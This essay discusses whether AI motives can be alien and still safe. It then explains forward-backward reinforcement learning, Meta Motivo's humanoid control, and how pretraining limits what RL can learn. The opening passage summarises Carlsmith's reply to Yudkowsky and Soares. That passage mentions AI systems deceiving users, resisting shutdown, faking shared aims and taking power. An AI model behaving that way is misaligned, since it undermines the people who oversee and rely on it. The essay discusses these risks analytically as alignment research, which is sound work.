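The persona selection model predicts familiar motives, but Joe Carlsmith thinks the motives of current and future AI systems may well be quite alien. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he asks how much that would matter. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to rewarded behaviour, and that these drives will cause catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations.

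Carlsmith compares an AI's motives to the way neural networks classify images. A network may tell cats from dogs in ways no person would, and it can be fooled by carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. It can still be reliable enough for everyday use, even on pictures unlike those in its training data. Similarly, if a tangle of alien drives already produces the good behaviour of today's models, those drives have generalised fairly well so far, and he finds it plausible that they could do so in more powerful systems.

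How much error we can tolerate in an AI system's motives depends on what the system is for. Carlsmith accepts that if a very powerful system optimised the long-term future for slightly wrong values, the result could be worthless to people. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that the most important requirement for this is that the system rejects harmful options, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. It can reject them for reasons no human would have. He thinks the bad behaviour seen so far mostly involves goals people can understand, such as finishing a task or staying helpful, but warns that this could change quickly.

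He also admits that alien motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and that his argument doesn't cover models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. A system that avoids forbidden actions might also find a harmful one that nobody had thought to forbid. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he agrees with them that if smarter-than-human systems had strange drives, relying on them to turn down chances to take power would be extremely dangerous.

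## A simulated body trained on human movement

When a language model does badly at an odd goal, it may have misread the description. A goal written as a formula is much harder to misread. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body and takes its goals in this form. Each goal is a reward function, which gives a score to every state the body can be in, and users can change it without retraining the model. Because Meta Motivo learned partly from recordings of people moving, we can ask whether it is better at human movements than at others.

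### From a reward to a policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent trains for one reward function and has to train again for the next. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposes a way to train once, before anyone has chosen a reward. In this forward-backward method, the agent first acts without rewards and learns to predict where its actions lead in the long run. A short calculation then turns any reward function into a vector (a list of numbers), which selects a policy (a rule for choosing actions).

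Suppose a robot stands in a hall with one door to a kitchen and another to a garden, and can't come back through either. At each step it collects the reward for the place it has reached, and each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The steps then add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The table shows how the robot would divide those 10 steps, and its total if the hall pays 1 per step, the kitchen 2 and the garden 5:

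| What the robot does | Hall | Kitchen | Garden | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the kitchen | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Enters the garden | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Waits one step, then enters the garden | 1 | 0 | 9 | 46 |

The forecasts in the middle columns don't depend on the rewards. If the kitchen's reward changes to 8, the robot only has to multiply again to find that the kitchen is now worth 80. But the last row depends on what the robot plans to do after waiting, so each policy needs its own forecast there.

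No table could hold these forecasts for a realistic environment, so the method compresses them into two learned functions. B(s) gives d numbers for each state s. F(s, a, z) gives d numbers for taking action a in state s and then following the policy that belongs to the vector z. Training adjusts both until multiplying them together reproduces the forecasts. For a new reward function r, the agent then computes

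z = average of r(s) × B(s) over states in the training data

value of action a in state s = F(s, a, z) · z

and takes the action with the highest value. In the example, B could be (1, 0, 0) for the hall, (0, 1, 0) for the kitchen and (0, 0, 1) for the garden. If the data contain each place equally often, z is (1, 2, 5) divided by three, and the division doesn't affect which action is best.

This is close to runtime orthogonality by design, since the objective is an input and the networks stay the same. The agent doesn't plan when it is given a reward function. In Millidge's terms, it is an amortised optimiser for all reward functions at once, so it has to do all the learning that full generality requires in advance.

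### Why the guarantee fails in practice

Touati and Ollivier proved that if F and B reproduce the forecasts exactly, the method finds an optimal policy for every bounded reward function. Exact reproduction is possible in a finite environment if d is large enough. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) showed that d must be at least the number of states times the number of actions. With a smaller d, the predicted values are badly wrong for some reward functions. A body that moves continuously has infinitely many states, so no finite d is enough.

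Suppose the robot's B gives each place only two numbers, and the kitchen and garden both get (0, 1). If the reward is 1 in the kitchen and −1 in the garden, the two contributions cancel and z is zero. The objective is simple and easy to achieve, but for this robot it is the same as having no objective. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that any reward uncorrelated with B counts as zero. A milder form of the problem is blurring, as in a small maze with d = 25, where their agent often stopped right next to its goal.

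*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the favourable case, where the reward is an exact weighted sum of the learned features and the method recovers an optimal policy. The rewards a limited system can handle therefore depend on its features, which depend on its training data.

Missing data also cause a problem. The average that defines z covers only states in the data, so a reward for reaching a state the agent has never visited adds nothing to z. Touati and Ollivier say that their method doesn't solve the problem of exploration. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents that learn from a fixed dataset can also make errors when they extrapolate beyond it.

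Training may not find the exact solution even in a tiny environment. Zheng and colleagues tried the method in one with three states, arranged like the hall and its two rooms. The forecasts and policies depend on each other, and clear errors remained after 100,000 training steps. A simpler variant, which learns forecasts for one fixed policy, converged almost perfectly. It also scored higher than the original on eight of ten groups of control tasks, though often by very little. But it improves on the fixed policy only once, so it isn't guaranteed in general to find the best policy.

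Some objectives also can't be written as rewards for single states, so a claim to handle every reward doesn't cover every goal. For example, an agent might have to visit every room of a house equally often, which depends on the whole pattern of its visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) reports that the original method is generally suboptimal for this wider class of objectives.

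### Why the body needed human examples

The simulated body has 23 joints that the model can move. Thirty times a second, the model receives 358 numbers describing the body's state and sends back 69 that control the joints. An agent that tries random actions mostly falls over. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained the plain forward-backward method on this body, its score was 10 per cent of that achieved by agents trained separately for each reward. It had learned roughly how to stand up but couldn't stay standing. METRA, a method that encourages an agent to behave in many different ways, did even worse. It learned to lie still on the floor in various positions, which satisfied its measure of variety.

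The researchers therefore added 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing, throwing and doing things around the house. They left out movements that involved objects. The recordings show where the body was but not which control signals would produce the movement, so the model couldn't simply copy actions. Instead, another network (a discriminator) learned to tell recorded states from the model's own, and the model earned credit for states that looked recorded. It learned to choose actions that maximise

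F(s, a, z) · z + α Q(s, a, z)

where Q is the credit it can expect in future and α sets the strength of the pull towards human movement. Each recording also has its own vector, the average of B over its frames, so the pull is towards the recordings that fit the current objective.

Tirinzoni and colleagues wanted this term because the plain method does little to determine which policies the model learns when d is limited. They suspect that the body can do too many things for the model to learn them all, and that the recordings focus it on the ones people care about.

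The recordings also affect which objectives the model is trained on. During training, 60 per cent of its vectors came from recordings, 20 per cent from states it had reached and 20 per cent were random. When all the vectors came from recordings, its scores on reward tasks fell and it got no better at imitating recordings. When all of them were random, it did much worse at everything. Like pretraining on text, the mixture gives common purposes more weight, but it also includes random vectors, which have no equivalent in pretraining and train the model on objectives that no person demonstrated.

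This practice seems to have had some effect. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran policies for 10,000 random vectors and compared the movements with the recordings. Most of the movements weren't close copies of any recording, whereas two earlier methods trained on the same data used more of their capacity to reproduce the recordings.

A test on a simpler two-legged walker helps to explain what the examples contribute. Here they came from other trained agents rather than from people, and the tests used directions and speeds that the examples didn't cover. Scores are a percentage of what an agent trained for each task achieved:

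| How the walker learned | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain method, collecting its own data | 19 |
| Plain method, with data from an exploration program | 52 |
| The same, with examples added to the data | 60 |
| Method with a pull towards the examples | 71 |

Most of the gain came from seeing enough of what the body can do, which an exploration program could provide without any examples. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the same program wouldn't work for the humanoid. More recent methods, such as the one in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025), direct the agent to explore where its forecasts are most uncertain. If such a method worked for a human-like body, a version that didn't learn from people could stay upright, and researchers could compare it with one that did.

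### Forty-five reward functions

The main test used 45 reward functions, each giving up to 1 point per step for 300 steps, or ten seconds. For each one, Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained a specialist agent from scratch and kept the best of five runs. Meta Motivo averaged 152 points and the specialists 250. The model's score as a share of the specialist's, averaged across tasks, was 61 per cent, and a version with over ten times as many parameters reached 72 per cent.

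The table breaks down the results for the smaller version. The last column is for a planner that used no human data, but could try out its actions in a perfect copy of the simulator:

| Kind of task | Number | Specialist's score | Meta Motivo (% of specialist) | Planner (% of specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 89 | 82 |
| Walking and running | 8 | 251 | 87 | 102 |
| Sitting, lying, crouching, splits | 6 | 275 | 71 | 88 |
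| Moving with the hips low | 4 | 271 | 67 | 100 |
| Standing with the hands at set heights | 9 | 267 | 57 | 36 |
| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 48 | 54 |
| Rotating about one axis | 6 | 252 | 40 | 85 |
| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 38 | 74 |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 16 | 1 |

The planner needed at least half an hour for each ten-second attempt, while Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to process the reward and carry out the movement.

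Meta Motivo seems good at movements people make all day and bad at ones they make rarely. The planner's scores suggest that difficulty isn't the only reason. The planner had no human examples and did nearly as well at rotating as at standing, while Meta Motivo's score fell by more than half. But the planner failed almost completely at the handstand, so a solution to that task may simply be hard to find. Jumping and the handstand are also single tasks, and category averages can hide wide variation. On rotation, Meta Motivo scored between 1 and 80 per cent depending on the axis and direction.

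### Missing, rare or just difficult

Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the model struggles with tasks unlike the recordings, such as movement on the ground. They don't count how many recordings resemble each task, so their results can't show how closely the model's failures match gaps in the data. However, when they sorted some of the recordings by type, they found movements from the weakest categories, namely jumps, crawls, and headstands or cartwheels. The vectors for the corresponding rewards fell among the vectors for recordings of the right type, so the model had connected those rewards with suitable movements.

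In a second test, the model had to reach 50 still poses, 38 from the training recordings and 12 from recordings the researchers had held back. Its success rate was zero to two decimal places for 16 of them, including ordinary poses such as lying on one side, sitting with hands on legs and a push-up position. At least four of those 16 must have come from the training recordings. The specialists could reach all but one of the 16, so a pose's presence in the training recordings was not enough for the model to learn to reach it.

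Crawling scores depended heavily on the exact task. Holding still in a crawling position, face down, earned 90 per cent of the specialist's score, but moving in that position at a target speed of 2 earned 8 per cent. That speed counts as walking in the upright tasks, and people seldom crawl as fast as they walk. The low score could reflect a lack of fast crawling in the human data, even though crawling itself is familiar, but fast crawling may also be harder to learn.

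The nine tasks with the hands at set heights come closest to a fair test, because the body only has to stand still and the specialists scored between 264 and 274 on all of them. A low hand is below 0.8 metres, a medium one between 1.4 and 1.6, and a high one above 1.8. Meta Motivo's scores, as a percentage of the specialist's, were:

| | Right hand low | Right hand medium | Right hand high |
|---|---|---|---|
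| **Left hand low** | 102 | 37 | 91 |
| **Left hand medium** | 50 | 33 | 28 |
| **Left hand high** | 61 | 39 | 75 |

The model averaged 82 per cent when neither hand had to be at medium height and 37 per cent when at least one did. Medium height isn't hard for every method, since the planner reached 51 per cent with both hands at medium height but never scored above 15 per cent when a hand had to be high.

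One explanation is that people let their hands hang or raise them fully more often than they hold them at about head height. Another is that the medium range is only 20 centimetres wide while the other two are open-ended, and a compressed representation blurs fine detail, as it did in the maze. The results also varied greatly between training runs. Counting how often hands are at each height in the recordings would help decide between these explanations.

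A small dimension d seems to hurt unusual movements first. With d at 32 or 64, the model didn't learn several of the hardest tasks and poses, such as cartwheels, backflips and yoga poses. The hardest movements are probably also the rarest in the data. Results improved as d rose to 128 or 256, then fell at 512, which the researchers attribute mostly to training settings that didn't suit the larger size.

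The later system *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* names Meta Motivo as the team's initial inspiration. BFM-Zero's reward tasks are walking and turning, holding the wrists at set heights, and sitting and crouching. These are all ordinary human movements, so they don't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty either.

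### Looking human and earning reward

Tirinzoni and colleagues also showed 50 people videos of Meta Motivo and the specialists, without saying which was which. On the reward tasks, the raters found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and the specialist in 4 per cent. They judged the two about equally successful, even though the specialists earned far more reward. On the still poses, they found Meta Motivo more human-like in 69 per cent of cases and the specialist in 6 per cent.

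What the formula counts as success differs from what a person would accept. One test reward gave a point whenever the body's horizontal speed was above a threshold, but did not specify direction or style. A specialist trained on it moved in a completely unnatural way. Meta Motivo ran straight ahead, probably because people in the recordings mostly run that way. A user who meant "run" would be happier with Meta Motivo, since the recordings supplied the direction and style missing from the formula.

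The same tendency could be a handicap when the formula is exactly what the user wants. If the user only wants the left elbow kept level with the right knee, and the reward is for doing that, a pull towards recorded postures could only interfere. This is similar to the case of the language model that picked up a useless key, except that here the researchers added the tendency on purpose and can adjust its strength.

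The gap between 61 and 100 per cent doesn't measure that handicap, because each specialist had a whole training run for one reward, while Meta Motivo had to compress countless objectives into 256 numbers. It would probably have fallen short even without any pull towards human movement. The versions without human data did far worse, because they never learned to control the body.

### Comparison with language models

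The simulated body needs balance for many different goals, much as larger plans often need money and permits. Human recordings helped the model learn to balance, which should also help it with rewards that no person has pursued. The same reasoning supports the idea that what language models learn from human data transfers to a broad range of goals.

The forward-backward method also allows an unusually precise description of one possible failure, in which a system can't pursue an objective because its internal features don't distinguish success from failure, as with the kitchen and the garden. The system would look indifferent to an objective it never had in a usable form. A language model might fail in the same way on a goal that depends on a distinction people never draw. But unlike Meta Motivo, it can work around the problem by restating the goal in words, reasoning step by step or writing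 a program that measures the difference.

Meta Motivo's scores don't carry over to language models. It learns by acting in a simulator and observing the results, whereas a pretrained language model has learned only from text. Meta Motivo's tasks last ten seconds and involve no money, allies or long chains of subgoals. A separate term in its training pushes it towards human behaviour, while in a language model that tendency is spread through everything the model has learned. Finally, Meta Motivo's reward is exact, so the experiment can't show how well a system would interpret a strange objective described in a prompt or implanted by training.

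The separate term allows an experiment that would be very hard to run on a language model. Researchers could train several copies with different values of α and test each on pairs of rewards, one for a common human posture and one for something like the elbow and the knee. They would choose pairs on which specialists score equally well and learn equally fast. If a stronger pull lowered scores only on the strange rewards, human data would be causing the competence gap. If scores on both kinds rose together, the model would mostly be learning to control its body from the recordings. Touati and Ollivier also describe how to correct a policy with further training on the actual reward, so researchers could use the same copies to measure how quickly any gap closes.

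## Reinforcement learning towards behaviour the training data made unlikely

Developers can also train a language model further by reinforcement learning, which makes the choices behind its better-scoring attempts more likely. As with the stolen lunches in the office game, this training can only reinforce what the model actually does, and at first that depends on pretraining. Any skew left by pretraining may therefore persist for some objectives.

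### Puzzles with a known prior

Nobody knows exactly how unlikely pretraining makes a given behaviour in an ordinary language model. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by writing the pretraining data themselves. Their models, most of which had just 10.7 million parameters, learned only from 9 million short text games.

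In each game, one to three obstacles block the way out of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. The usual tool for a locked chest is a key, which normally works 80 per cent of the time, while the other tool, say a hammer, does nothing. In some games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed rule. The researchers tested nine rules of this kind and used 30 others to fill out the data.

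If a rule changes in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

P = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With ν at 5 per cent, P is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. A player with one try left wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − P) using the key and P using the hammer, so the hammer is better once P passes 44 per cent. The player should therefore use the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two.

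A scripted player produced the games. It knew these probabilities and switched to the hammer with probability P, which after two failures means 57 per cent of the time. The researchers could adjust three things:

- Exposure is how many games include a rule (900, 9,000 or 90,000).
- Reliability is how rarely the rule changes. In the main comparison, it changed in 5 or 30 per cent of games.
- Rarity is how seldom the data show a timely switch. To make it rarer, the researchers gave most games to a second scripted player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times. The share of decisions after two failures that showed the switch then ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000.

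### What the models learned from rewards

When the first player had produced all the games, the pretrained models copied its habits closely. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then rewarded them for leaving the room within a few moves. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer over the key, in per cent:

| Rule changes in | Failures so far | Scripted player | Before rewards | After rewards |
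|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of games | 1 | 21 | 22 | 10 |
| 5% of games | 2 | 57 | 56 | 77 |
| 30% of games | 1 | 68 | 67 | 84 |

Each change was towards the better choice. On new problems, training closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the pretrained models and the best possible player. The models also caught up on rules they had seen in only 900 games, so low exposure did no lasting harm as long as they sometimes made the right move.

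Making the switch itself rare in the data had a much larger effect. When it made up 1 in 23 decisions, models learned it in 21 of 30 training runs. When it made up 1 in 232 or fewer, they learned it in none of 90 runs. The key still earned rewards in most games, so training cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the nine rules. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs, and on some but not all in the other 19. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. This is encouraging for unfamiliar objectives, because practice on some problems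 improved behaviour on others. But all the rules had the same structure, so the result doesn't show that the habit would carry over to a different kind of problem.

### How many successes training needs

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the model never succeeds and training has nothing to reinforce. An even chance of at least one success would take about 693,000 attempts.

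Reinforcement learning usually needs more than one success. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used GRPO, a common method in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, its reward is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below, so training favours what the model did in the successful attempt. If all four fail, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that group.

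The researchers therefore estimated, before training, how many groups would contain at least one win with the new tool. About one run in ten learned to switch when the estimate was 10 groups, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. In the table, the expected groups rest on an invented figure, a 1 per cent chance that any attempt at a changed problem switches in time and wins. The last column gives the actual results:

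| Training problems | Attempts in a group | Groups with a changed rule (5%) | Expected successful groups | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,600, each seen once | 4 | 1,280 | 50 | 9 of 10 |
| 400, each seen once | 256 | 20 | 18 | 1 of 10 |
| 400, each seen eight times | 256 | 160 | 148 | 10 of 10 |

In the second row, even a model that won in every changed group would have only about 20 successful groups. The third row uses eight times as many attempts as the others.

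Some of the runs that had failed also succeeded with more training. When the researchers multiplied the training budget by four or eight, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly as predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that an even chance of learning it would take about 40 times the original budget. So the training required rose roughly in proportion to the switch's rarity, but rarity didn't impose a fixed limit on what could be learned.

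The threshold of 35 applies only to these puzzles and this training method, and lower learning rates doubled or tripled it. If it held for a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance, the model would need about 35 million attempts, far too many for an agent that takes an hour per attempt. The largest model in the study also had only 85 million parameters. The researchers tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, a public model pretrained on ordinary text, but it won only 60 per cent of the unchanged games, so they couldn't run the same training on it.

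The objective was always to leave the room, and pretraining had made only one way of leaving unlikely. A strange final objective causes the same difficulty only if success requires unlikely behaviour. A model would often succeed with the brass plates for lighthouses, for example, so rewards could improve its performance from the start.

### The price of leaving the pretrained policy

Even when a model does succeed, developers may limit how far it can change. They often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model's choices move away from those of the model they started with, partly to stop it exploiting flaws in the scoring. With this penalty, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in a few lines, the best policy satisfies

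new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model was 100,000 times as likely to write an ordinary plan as a strange one. The strange plan becomes equally likely when exp(extra reward / β) = 100,000, so the extra reward it needs is β × ln 100,000, or about 11.5β:

| Strength of penalty (β) | Extra reward needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.46 |
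| 0.1 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 11.5 |

If rewards run from 0 to 1, only the first is possible. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give a β of 0.04 as an example of a common value in training with automatically checked answers. At that value, if the strange plan earned 1 and the ordinary one 0, the strange plan would end up about 720,000 times as likely as the ordinary one. With β at 0.1, the ordinary plan would still be between four and five times as likely as the strange one.

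The required reward rises slowly as the strange plan becomes rarer. If the old ratio were ten billion to one, the extra reward would only double, to 0.92 with β at 0.04. But finding the strange plan by chance would take about 100,000 times as many attempts. So when the penalty is weak, exploration usually limits training more than the size of the reward does. The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reward is high enough to produce a response whose old probability was exactly zero.

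Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried a very strong penalty, with β at 1, and found that runs needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn a rule. But they counted a rule as learned once the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points, so the result shows that learning could begin under a strong penalty, not how far it could go.

### What pretraining covers

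In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask when pretraining leaves good responses likely enough for later methods to find. They start from a reference that responds well and measure the share of its responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the reference does. A smaller share means better coverage. Suppose the reference gives each of two good answers half the time, and the model gives them with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001. The model makes the first answer 5 times less likely and the second 5,000 times less likely, so the share is half when N is 100 and zero when N is 10,000.

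They prove that a simple method, drawing N responses and keeping the best, works if and only if the model has good coverage. Reinforcement learning probably needs something similar, though they say this is less well understood. They also prove that training a model to predict the next token tends to give it good coverage of its training data, even when its average prediction error remains large.

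This helps to explain why reinforcement learning after pretraining works so well for human-typical objectives. But the argument assumes that the training data already contain good responses to the task with reasonable probability, and Chen and colleagues see little hope of good coverage otherwise. That assumption is doubtful for an objective the data don't represent. A model could still reach a good response by combining familiar parts, as the coding agents did when they used Python to write Brainfuck, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

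### Ciphers and chess puzzles

Marks and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that suggest different answers to how much post-training can add. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained models, after further training on difficult chess puzzles, seem to have acquired abilities the original models lacked.

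McCoy and colleagues found that models had difficulty using rare shifts, and the cipher result extends this to learning a scheme. However, models seem able to learn something about a new code without any change to their weights. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced words in the prompt according to a new substitution, and six models did slightly but consistently better when the substitution was reversible.

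A larger chess study supports both sides. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning about puzzles, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard ones, the rewards sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but they also strengthened wrong moves that the model had preferred. The trained models still had trouble finding lines of more than five moves.

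The rare moves here were much more likely than one in a million. Ciphers and chess puzzles are also familiar pursuits, so these studies are evidence about learning new skills for ordinary goals. A developer with solved puzzles or decoded messages can add them to the training data, so the model doesn't have to find the answers by chance. For an objective that nobody has pursued, somebody would first have to work out what a good answer looks like.

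It would also help to know whether a model has learned a new skill or started to use one it already had. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, sometimes only a single example. If a few examples were enough for a model to do well at a strange objective, the earlier low scores would mostly reflect a failure to use skills it already had.

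### Learning chess without human games

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need human data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started from random play and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, and lost none. During training, it had discovered the 12 most popular human openings.

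Several features of chess made this possible. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so it could simulate games quickly to look ahead, and it ran 800 simulations for each move in training. The rules also gave every finished game a score of −1, 0 or 1. Its network chose from 4,672 possible moves, with the illegal ones ruled out by the program. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so it could sometimes win even as a beginner. If it had started by playing only against Stockfish, it would have lost almost every game and had little to learn from, like a GRPO group in which every attempt fails.

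This training doesn't depend on people caring about checkmate. It should still work if the aim were to get the king across the board first, though a programmer would have to change the scoring, because Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings for three very different games. A system trained without human games would also have no habits of ordinary chess to overcome.

However, AlphaZero learned each game separately, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero's success therefore supports design orthogonality but not runtime orthogonality.

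Shen and colleagues say that training language models only from experience isn't yet practical, because there are too many possible outputs and a random model would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes some behaviour unlikely, but it also makes many useful sentences likely enough for rewards to improve them.

### Which strange objectives allow practice

An objective can be alien to people and still have the features that helped AlphaZero:

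| Objective | One attempt takes | What could score it |
|---|---|---|
| Get the king across the board first | Seconds in a simulation | The rules of the game |
| Match the parcels left at depots to the digits of pi | Seconds in a simulation of delivery rounds | A short program |
| Keep pigeons equally divided between sun and shade | A day in the square | A camera and a counting program |
| Match open doors to left-handed people awake | At least a night in a whole town | A continuous survey of every household |

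The parcels have no more human purpose than the doors, but a model could practise with them millions of times. Its progress would also depend on how the developer scores the attempts. If there are 12 depots and the model leaves between 0 and 9 parcels at each one at random, its chance of matching all 12 digits is one in a trillion. It would probably never learn if only a perfect match earned a reward. If each correct digit earned a twelfth of a point, most groups of attempts would contain some that scored higher than others, so the model could start learning at once.

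How to give partial credit is less obvious for the doors. The developer would have to decide whether it is better to be off by 20 all night or exactly right until three in the morning and then off by 200. The stated objective doesn't determine which is better, and training would push the model towards whichever answer the developer wrote into the reward.

Giving the model practice is a bigger obstacle. A real town allows only one attempt a night, and the residents would soon stop the experiment. A developer could build a simulated town, but what the model learned there would be useful only if the simulation correctly represented when people sleep, why they leave doors open, and how they react when somebody keeps closing them.
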